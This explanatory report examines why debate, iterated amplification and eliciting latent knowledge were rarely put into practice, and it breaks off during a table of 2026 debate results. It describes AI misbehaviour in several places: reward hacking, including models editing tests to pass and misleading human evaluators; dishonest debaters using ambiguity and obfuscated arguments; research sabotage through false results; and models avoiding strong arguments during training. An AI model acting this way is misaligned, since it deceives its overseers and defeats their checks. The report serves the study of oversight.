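# Why debate, iterated amplification and other AI alignment proposals were rarely implemented

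## The oversight problem and what counts as implementing a proposal

Debate, iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge are proposals from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers at OpenAI published debate and iterated amplification in 2018, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published eliciting latent knowledge in December 2021. Developers train AI systems by grading their outputs, and all three proposals address tasks whose outputs no person can grade unaided. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on such tasks scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses the term for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

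The proposals became well known among alignment researchers, but for years almost nobody trained a capable model with any of them. To see why, it helps to know the ordinary training methods they would supplement or replace.

### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

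The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The standard assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, the rater picks A 50% of the time, and if A leads by 2, about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The last stage then maximises the average score, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its fine-tuned starting point. Neither objective contains a term for whether an answer is correct, so correctness affects training only through the raters' choices.

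Suppose a company asks a coding agent to rewrite the part of its payment system that issues refunds, and the agent returns a change to sixty files. A rater has ten minutes to compare two versions. Version A comes with a tidy explanation and passes the few checks the rater thinks to run, but it pays twice if two requests for the same refund arrive at almost the same moment. Version B handles that case, but its code is longer and harder to follow. The rater picks A. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give points for tidy explanations and for passing obvious checks, but not to deduct points for the double payment. The last stage of training then pushes the language model towards tidy explanations and passing obvious checks. Earning high reward by exploiting errors in the grading instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking.

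In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on programming problems. Their evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues trained a coding model with an automatic reward for programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. After training, the students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that they accepted rose by 18.3 points. Some of these wrong programs passed every test the evaluators had designed. A parallel experiment used questions about long passages and a reward model fitted to human judgements. There,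 the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

The students would presumably have caught more with a few hours per program. But commercial raters also work under time limits, and the amount of material is growing. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They warn that the volume of code could overwhelm reviewers long before the code becomes too complex for an expert to understand.

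### Replacing the rater

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program that checks answers, for example by comparing a calculation with a known result or running code against a test suite. This has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, but it covers only what the program checks. The refund tests include only the cases that somebody thought to write down, and no test settles whether the code will be easy to maintain. Reward hacking also still occurs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which training against a flawed checker raises reward while correctness falls. It also shows that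 the data available during such training are not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers that the checker accepts. The paper's remedy needs extra information about correctness from audits.

A program can check even less of the work in research. Li and colleagues consider an agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. A sound project follows rules that the assignment doesn't state, such as not computing statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then choosing the most surprising one to analyse. Even an expert would find the finished work very difficult to judge directly.

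Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that an AI judge supplies the ratings, which offers speed and breadth. In a Google DeepMind blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe fast human judgement as hopelessly impractical for agent runs that reach millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. But an AI judge also makes errors, and the model in training learns to exploit them. In the paper behind the post, which has the same title, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems against a weaker AI judge. The judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

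### The three proposals

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge about the answer to a question, and each is trained to win the judge's verdict. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a judge who could not assess all sixty files of the refund change could still assess the single disputed line that the argument narrows to.

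*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. In this method, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. Repeating the cycle with the improved model should gradually extend training to tasks that no person could judge as a whole.

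*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model may internally represent facts that the camera misses, for instance that a thief has replaced a diamond with a fake. The proposal is to find a way to train the model to report such facts truthfully when people cannot check the report.

Debate and amplification are training procedures. In the 2018 debate game, both agents state their answers and then argue about them to produce an accurate reward. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over "it suffices to stop" after the answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the first debater's opening response when they deploy the model. Christiano and colleagues write that amplification's division into subquestions is also "discarded as an artifact of training", and the finished model may solve the problem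 in a quite different way.

So a person who prompts two chatbots to argue and reads the transcript has not implemented debate, because neither model is rewarded or updated. The exercise can show whether arguments help a judge decide, which is a precondition for debate to work, but not what happens after thousands of rounds in which the debaters adapt to that judge's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that problems arise during this adaptation. For the same reason, an agent that hands parts of a job to other agents is not performing amplification unless some model then trains on the combined result.

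Eliciting latent knowledge differs from proposals such as debate because Christiano, Cotra and Xu present it as an "open problem". Their report describes a series of training strategies and gives a counterexample to each, so it contains no method that a programmer could implement and expect to solve the problem. People can still implement a candidate solution, but it may fail.

### Five levels of implementation

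"Implemented" can mean anything from a simulation on a laptop to a step in producing a commercial model, so this report distinguishes five levels of implementation.

1. Written argument. Somebody describes a method and reasons about whether it would work, perhaps with proofs. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven schemes entirely at this level.
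2. Toy experiment or trial with human stand-ins. Small systems run the method on an artificial problem, or people play the parts meant for AI. In the first debate experiment two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the paper, also introduced a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The first amplification experiments replaced the human with a hand-coded algorithm.
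3. Inference-only experiment with language models. Researchers prompt existing models to play the roles of a scheme, and no model learns from the outcome.
4. Training a capable model. The signal that defines the scheme, such as a debate verdict or an amplified answer, changes the weights of a general language model that could already do useful work. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 debate training belongs here.
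5. Routine use by a developer. A company applies the scheme as a regular part of making the models that it releases or relies on. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of frontier laboratories, the developers of the most advanced models, using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies disclose only part of how they train, so undocumented use remains possible.

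Although the 2018 amplification experiments trained a neural network, they count only as level two because it learned five artificial puzzles from scratch. Borrowing one ingredient of a proposal does not count as implementing it unless that ingredient is its defining feature. Debate requires two sides whose rewards from the judge's verdict are opposed, so an AI critic that comments on answers is not enough. For amplification, the model must learn from answers it helped assemble. The levels record what someone built, regardless of how well it worked, so a training run that ended in reward hacking still counts as level four. For eliciting latent knowledge, the level applies to the candidate solution being tested.

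### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation for the shortage of work at levels four and five is a lack of reference implementations, which are working code that a method's authors release publicly for others to run and adapt. Without one, every newcomer has to build a system in which several models interact and learn, which is harder than fine-tuning a single model. If this was the main obstacle, experiments should multiply soon after somebody releases such code, and proposals with public code should attract more follow-up than comparable proposals without it. Large laboratories employ engineers who can write their own code, so a long delay there would be strong evidence against this explanation.

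The methods may have been immature, either because the models were too weak or because the protocols were flawed. OpenAI's 2018 announcement called the language modelling of the day "insufficient for this task", which is why its debates were about pixels. If weak models were the problem, an unchanged protocol should begin to work as models improve. Stronger models would not fix a flawed protocol, such as one in which a skilled liar can beat an honest debater, and might make the flaw worse. Progress would then depend on someone repairing the rules. In either case, the record should contain attempts that failed for reasons traceable to the method.

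Researchers may also have lacked suitable tasks. A convincing experiment needs a task that the judge cannot do alone, a ground truth (known correct answers for scoring the results) and room for the method to improve the model's score. These requirements are hard to meet together. Kenton and colleagues observe that if correct answers were available for a real task, a developer would train on them. In 2022 Anthropic gave a related reason why empirical work was not straightforward, which was that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. If suitable tasks were scarce, one would expect researchers to create the gap between model and judge artificially, by hiding information from the judge or choosing a weak one. One would also expect them to reuse the same few datasets and get results that depend heavily on the dataset. A shortage of tasks would explain the lack of experiments better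 than the lack of practical use, since a developer can train on a task without ground truth, though with little means of telling whether the training helped.

Perhaps these proposals were rarely implemented because the researchers who wrote them were not trying to build systems. Irving and colleagues stated their goal as laying out "theoretical and practical properties of debate" and left nearly all experiments to future work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a solution that worked "on paper" before testing it in practice. If this explanation is right, these researchers' later work should consist of proofs, counterexamples and restated problems, with few abandoned prototypes. There is some early evidence against it, since OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) announced that the company was working on scaling its methods up to "more interesting and realistic problems".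 The explanation is also incomplete, because other readers could try to implement a proposal whatever its authors intended.

That leaves the possibility that developers did not yet need the proposals. RLHF was good enough while people could still recognise a good answer most of the time, and RLVR supplied accurate rewards for mathematics and code with little effort. The proposals required more resources. OpenAI warned in 2018 that debating agents use more computation than agents that answer directly, so debate might lose out to less safe methods that use less. If this explanation is right, developers should keep patching RLHF and RLAIF for as long as patches suffice. They should turn to debate or amplification when reward hacking starts to damage products they care about, whether or not the theory has advanced.

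The hardest explanations to tell apart are that the methods were immature and that developers did not yet need them, because both predict that serious training would start only once models had become strong. If the methods were immature, there should have been earlier serious attempts that disappointed the people who made them. If developers did not need the methods, most of those with the means to try them should not have done so. The explanation may also differ between proposals. For example, missing code could have delayed debate or amplification, but not eliciting latent knowledge, for which nobody had an algorithm to code.

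## Debate as a theory: the 2018 game, the first trials and the search for a sound protocol

Debate is the oldest of the three proposals and has attracted the most theoretical work. In the version Irving and colleagues described in 2018, one round of the game goes as follows.

1. Both agents see a question, for instance where somebody should go on vacation.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
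3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

The agents train by self-play, as the strongest Go programs do, so when one side finds better arguments, the other has to find better replies. A model trained on people's verdicts would judge most rounds, because people could not judge them all.

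In the vacation example, Alice opens with Alaska and Bob with Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The full case for the best destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is informative only because each agent made its strongest argument at every turn. Similarly, a novice who cannot assess individual moves in Go can still count the score at the end of a game between two experts.

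Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, liars lose, and training should converge on both agents telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question. One of their worries was belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already like its conclusion.

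### What a weak judge can decide in theory

The mathematical case for debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent may give it a solution to check, it can settle the problems in NP, such as whether a workable timetable exists for a school. Each further turn of debate lets the judge settle more problems. With two turns, Alice wins if she has an opening that no reply from Bob can defeat. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time.

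Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499 to a judge who has time to test only one number. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests, and Alice loses. If all her counts had been right, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick out.

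Bob wins here because he always knows which half contains the error. The proof allows both debaters unlimited computation, and Irving and colleagues said it was only an analogy. A real debater might be sure that a total is wrong but not know where the mistake is.

### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters then saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. Both declared their digits at the start, then took turns revealing one pixel each. The judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels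 and 85.2% with four, even though the liar won an image if any of the nine false digits would have succeeded. When the liar did not have to declare a digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Well-chosen pixels helped the judge much more than random ones, and forcing the liar to commit also made a large difference. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations against the judge. The debaters also could not misreport a pixel, whereas a debater using language can say anything. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that Kovařík then used debate to train an image classifier.

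### Physics questions and evasive debaters

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's trials of debate in ordinary language in the second half of 2019. Knowledgeable people stood in for strong AI systems and debated questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the bar that high because they were looking for a clear, systematic advantage for honesty rather than a small statistical edge. They also said that a format that survived their attempts to break it could be used to train AI systems, which suggests that debate's inventors had some interest in building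 working systems.

At first the debaters exchanged free text, and online workers judged the transcripts, often in a hurry. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and asked new ones to regain control. Some broke the problem down misleadingly, so that each claim was true but together they supported the wrong answer.

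Barnes and colleagues responded by adding structure. Each debater broke an argument into a few claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged, and the honest side had 250 characters to explain the trick.

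The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know which step has since come under attack, so it cannot tailor its answer. If copies always give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If they contradict one another, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Programs are easy to copy, but human debaters had to imitate the rule, for example by rewinding the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which even the written proof of an answer may be exponentially long. Cross-examination also seemed to help in practice.

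### An error that nobody can find

Another difficulty came up when Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, or one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that the distances differed, and she could not find the mistake in it. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described this as a general weakness and named it the obfuscated argument problem.

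Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,024 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is false. Bob has good independent reasons to think the conclusion is wrong, but neither he nor Alice knows which step is false. As with the primes, each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, and Bob must say which half contains the error. He can only guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Otherwise, the dispute ends at a true step, the judge correctly accepts it, and Alice wins. A judge who instead checks 100 steps at random finds the error about 10% of the time, and would have to check 922 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

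Letting Bob win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere would not help, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 1,024 steps. The judge would see much the same thing in both cases: a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, in which every step anyone checks is correct.

Alice needs no special knowledge to build such an argument. Barnes and Christiano give a method in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then splits each claim in a similar way, using a new statement, which yields four claims, again with exactly one false. Ten rounds of splitting produce the 1,024 steps.

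Real arguments are less tidy, but Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments were hard to tell apart from obfuscated ones because they too contained dozens of claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. The evidence consisted of worked examples and the researchers' judgement, so nobody knows how often ordinary judges would have been fooled. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the problems debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA, roughly those for which a debater could write out the whole proof for checking. They also thought that machine learning experiments or theory would be more useful than further human trials.

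This history fits the explanation that the methods were immature. Two people who had proposed debate or worked on it early on tested it seriously at a well-funded laboratory and found a fault in its rules. Stronger models would probably not have fixed the fault by themselves, because a stronger model that argues dishonestly can also build a longer argument.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed a fix in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to spell out her argument until a person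 could check each step directly. If the argument has 1,024 steps, Bob goes through them all, predicts what a person would say about each, and finds the bad one.

People often disagree, so the paper also has a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose a model reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice leaves out one study because of its methods. She states a 75% probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, several raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings stays small only if the final answer doesn't change much when the probabilities of such judgements shift slightly.

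The proofs assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are wrong on some questions. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that there is a complete argument a person could check with enough time, and that Alice can write it all down. For the refund system of the previous section, she would have to document why every piece of code in sixty files works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that reasoning that is short in a form AI systems can judge may become infeasibly long when a person has to be able to judge each step. The debaters could save effort by exploring only part of the long version, but then they would be splitting claims again, which would bring back the problem of obfuscation.

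### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims and gave Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she has the direction right, and loses in proportion if she has it wrong. In the middle of the debate, the error is an inconsistency between Bob's earlier and later estimates. At the end, a human judgement determines the error.

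For example, Alice might offer ten subclaims, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that 90% is too high does no better. Alice therefore cannot profit from a flaw that nobody can find, whereas under the earlier rules she would have won.

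Some honest arguments fail under this protocol as well. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. A dishonest Bob can still give each a probability of 90%, while claiming that exactly one is false and that the conclusion therefore fails. Each of his figures is off by only 0.1, so Alice has little to correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. They also require that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's case, which makes it less useful but does not cause it to accept a false claim. For code, they suggest that Alice supply good test coverage, so that her case does not depend on any single test.

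The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on which Alice he faces. The bound on his computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the splits have to be small. The main theorem was wrong in the first version because of how the paper defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The corrected text dates from July 2026.

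### Random checks and a limit

In 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol. In the version by Li and colleagues, Alice labels each subclaim true or false. Bob then has two options, neither of which requires him to know which subclaim is false. If he shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and the debate continues there.

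Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice labels 66 as sound and supportive. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 are, so at least 17 of her 66 labels are false. Bob then has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false label by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false label could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject such an argument as too sensitive.

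The paper measures sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If a debate goes through d levels of splitting, one run exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 300 runs would expose the error about 99% of the time. Checking every subclaim would take about 970,000 human judgements if each claim split into 99 subclaims at each of the three levels. The guarantee now applies to every individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Such a strategy should be easier to learn in training than the one in the 2025 protocol, where Bob's best play depends on Alice's.

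Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better under the usual assumptions. If a protocol's only access to human judgement is through verdicts, it needs on the order of ρ^d of them. In the 1,024-step argument, each split has two halves that must both hold, so ρ is 2. With ten levels, ρ^d is 2^10, or 1,024, so the new protocol saves nothing. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano had already suspected that an argument could be trusted only if it was small enough to search or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong. Later theorems formalised this suspicion. They give debate a sound basis when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but help little with a long proof in which every line must be correct.

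### Whether debaters can learn the game

All these results concern debaters who already play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) objected that debate is a training method, so a theory of it must also cover whether a model can learn to give the right answers. A winning strategy may exist that training never finds. They added that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world than from raw computation, which makes learning central.

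In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. The debaters never see the correct answers and must infer from the verdicts how the judge decides. The researchers prove that for some problems two opposed debaters cannot learn the answers at all, while two cooperating debaters, who choose arguments for what the verdict will teach them, can learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes.

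Wrong verdicts also make training harder. In ordinary online learning, if 2% of the feedback is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls towards 2%. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which the error rate can stay many times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts. These worst cases, built for a proof about yes-or-no questions, show that a sound protocol does not guarantee successful training, but they don't show how often real tasks behave this way.

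### What a developer would still have needed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approached the question from the developer's side. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre, where a twelve-hour run replaces one or two weeks of human work. The developer trains it through debate and has to show that it plays the game well, that playing well means being mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the few remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. Several parts of the argument were missing:

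- **Stable arguments for real research questions.** Buhl and colleagues counted on the prover-estimator protocol, which was then still unpublished, to deal with obfuscation. They had no evidence to offer that small errors in the subclaims would leave the conclusions intact.
- **A guarantee that the model explores.** A model might avoid trying certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Nobody knew how to rule this out, and Buhl and colleagues called it a major gap.
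- **Evidence that training reaches the honest solution.** The theorems describe an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can gain by changing strategy. The available support came from games small enough to write out as a table, and a language model's strategies are far too numerous for that.
- **Reliable judges.** Buhl and colleagues expected random errors to wash out during training and worried about systematic ones. The 2026 learning results make the first assumption less comfortable, although the wrong verdicts in those proofs can follow the worst possible pattern and need not be random.
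- **Questions that step-by-step argument can settle.** An expert may know something from having seen thousands of examples and have no chain of reasoning to offer. The prover-estimator protocol also lacks cross-examination, so a term could change its meaning from one subclaim to the next, as in the iceberg debate.

Even with all of this in place, the company would have to keep training the agent while using it, and confine it to work where a few errors could do little damage. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

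That is a much higher standard than a developer needs to meet before trying debate as a source of reward. RLHF had no comparable proof, and companies adopted it because it improved their models. The gaps in the theory are a good reason not to rely on debate for safety, but they do not explain why so few developers tried training a model with it.

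## Debate with language models, from prompting to training

Before training a model by debate, a developer would want some evidence that hearing two opposed arguments helps a judge decide. OpenAI looked for this evidence in 2019 by having people debate physics questions. Another series of experiments began in 2022, and for the first few years nearly all of them used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. One debater defended the right answer, the other defended a tempting wrong one, and the judge had to choose without reading the story properly.

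### Reading-comprehension debates, 2022 to 2024

The earliest of these experiments involved no AI. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for each answer in up to 500 characters and to pick supporting quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story, the arguments and the quotations. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. The writers had worked separately, so neither argument replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that could be due to chance.

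Judges in both studies could search the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw only short excerpts that the debaters selected, and general knowledge did not help because the stories were fiction. The debaters were people, but hiding the text gave them the kind of advantage over the judge that a future AI system might have through greater ability.

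Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy, the baseline that most later studies adopted, in which one expert argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. The experimenter assigns the expert the wrong answer half the time, and the judge may ask questions. This imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which a rater who cannot check an answer hears only from the system that is rewarded for gaining approval. Judges reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after consultancies. Most of the debaters came from a university debate team. When GPT-4 took their place, the difference in accuracy vanished. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

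A few months later, a stronger model and more selection among arguments produced a clear benefit from debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, which was encouraging because training rewards persuasion. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

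### Limits of the shared design

When the judge cannot see the text, debate is partly a way to look things up, because the judge learns something new from every genuine quotation. A reviewer of the refund change described earlier can open all sixty files but lacks the time or understanding to review them. To find out how much debate's benefit depended on hidden text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested it on nine tasks, only three of which hid a text from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with a judge answering alone, however, debate clearly helped only on the tasks with a hidden text, and its advantage on mathematics, coding, logic and science questions was small or absent.

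Assigning the sides causes other problems. In the 2018 game, each agent chose its own answer and none had to lie. A consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time is wrong more often than a good assistant would be, which makes consultancy easy to beat. If the experimenter picks the answers, the experiment can measure only the judge's accuracy, but a developer wants to know whether training improves the answers a model gives.

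In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often. A developer would want a reward that favors right answers in this way, but nobody trained a model with it.

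The first two attempts to train debaters kept both the hidden text and the assigned sides. Ansh Radhakrishnan described one of them in a progress update from Anthropic (2023). It was part of a joint programme with New York University. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described the programme's aim as finding reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 to write arguments that convinced a judge model. Models in the company's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents, so here neither debater saw the other's argument.

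The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. However, the judge was also learning from correct answers during the same run, and stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate. Radhakrishnan thought the biggest bottleneck was the shortage of tasks and data.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the judge and the debater separately. They first tuned a version of GPT-4-Turbo to judge debates, using human verdicts from earlier studies, then kept it fixed while they trained a much smaller model, Llama3-8B, to debate. The debater wrote alternative speeches for the same side, each scored by the judge's confidence in that side at the end of the debate, and training made the higher-scoring speeches more likely. Judge accuracy rose by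 4 percentage points, although the debaters' reward never depended on the correct answers. Training consultants did not produce a similar gain.

But most of debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the judge read arguments from two independent consultants side by side, one for each answer. Refutation, which is supposed to expose lies, seems to have contributed little.

By the end of 2024, two groups had trained language models through debate, both on a single dataset and with modest results. One group was at a leading developer, so at least one company with the means had tried it.

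### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Later experiments let the stronger model give its own answer and showed the judge everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solves a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. A critic then agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

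Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table shows how much a critic changed the judges' scores, in percentage points.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
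| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
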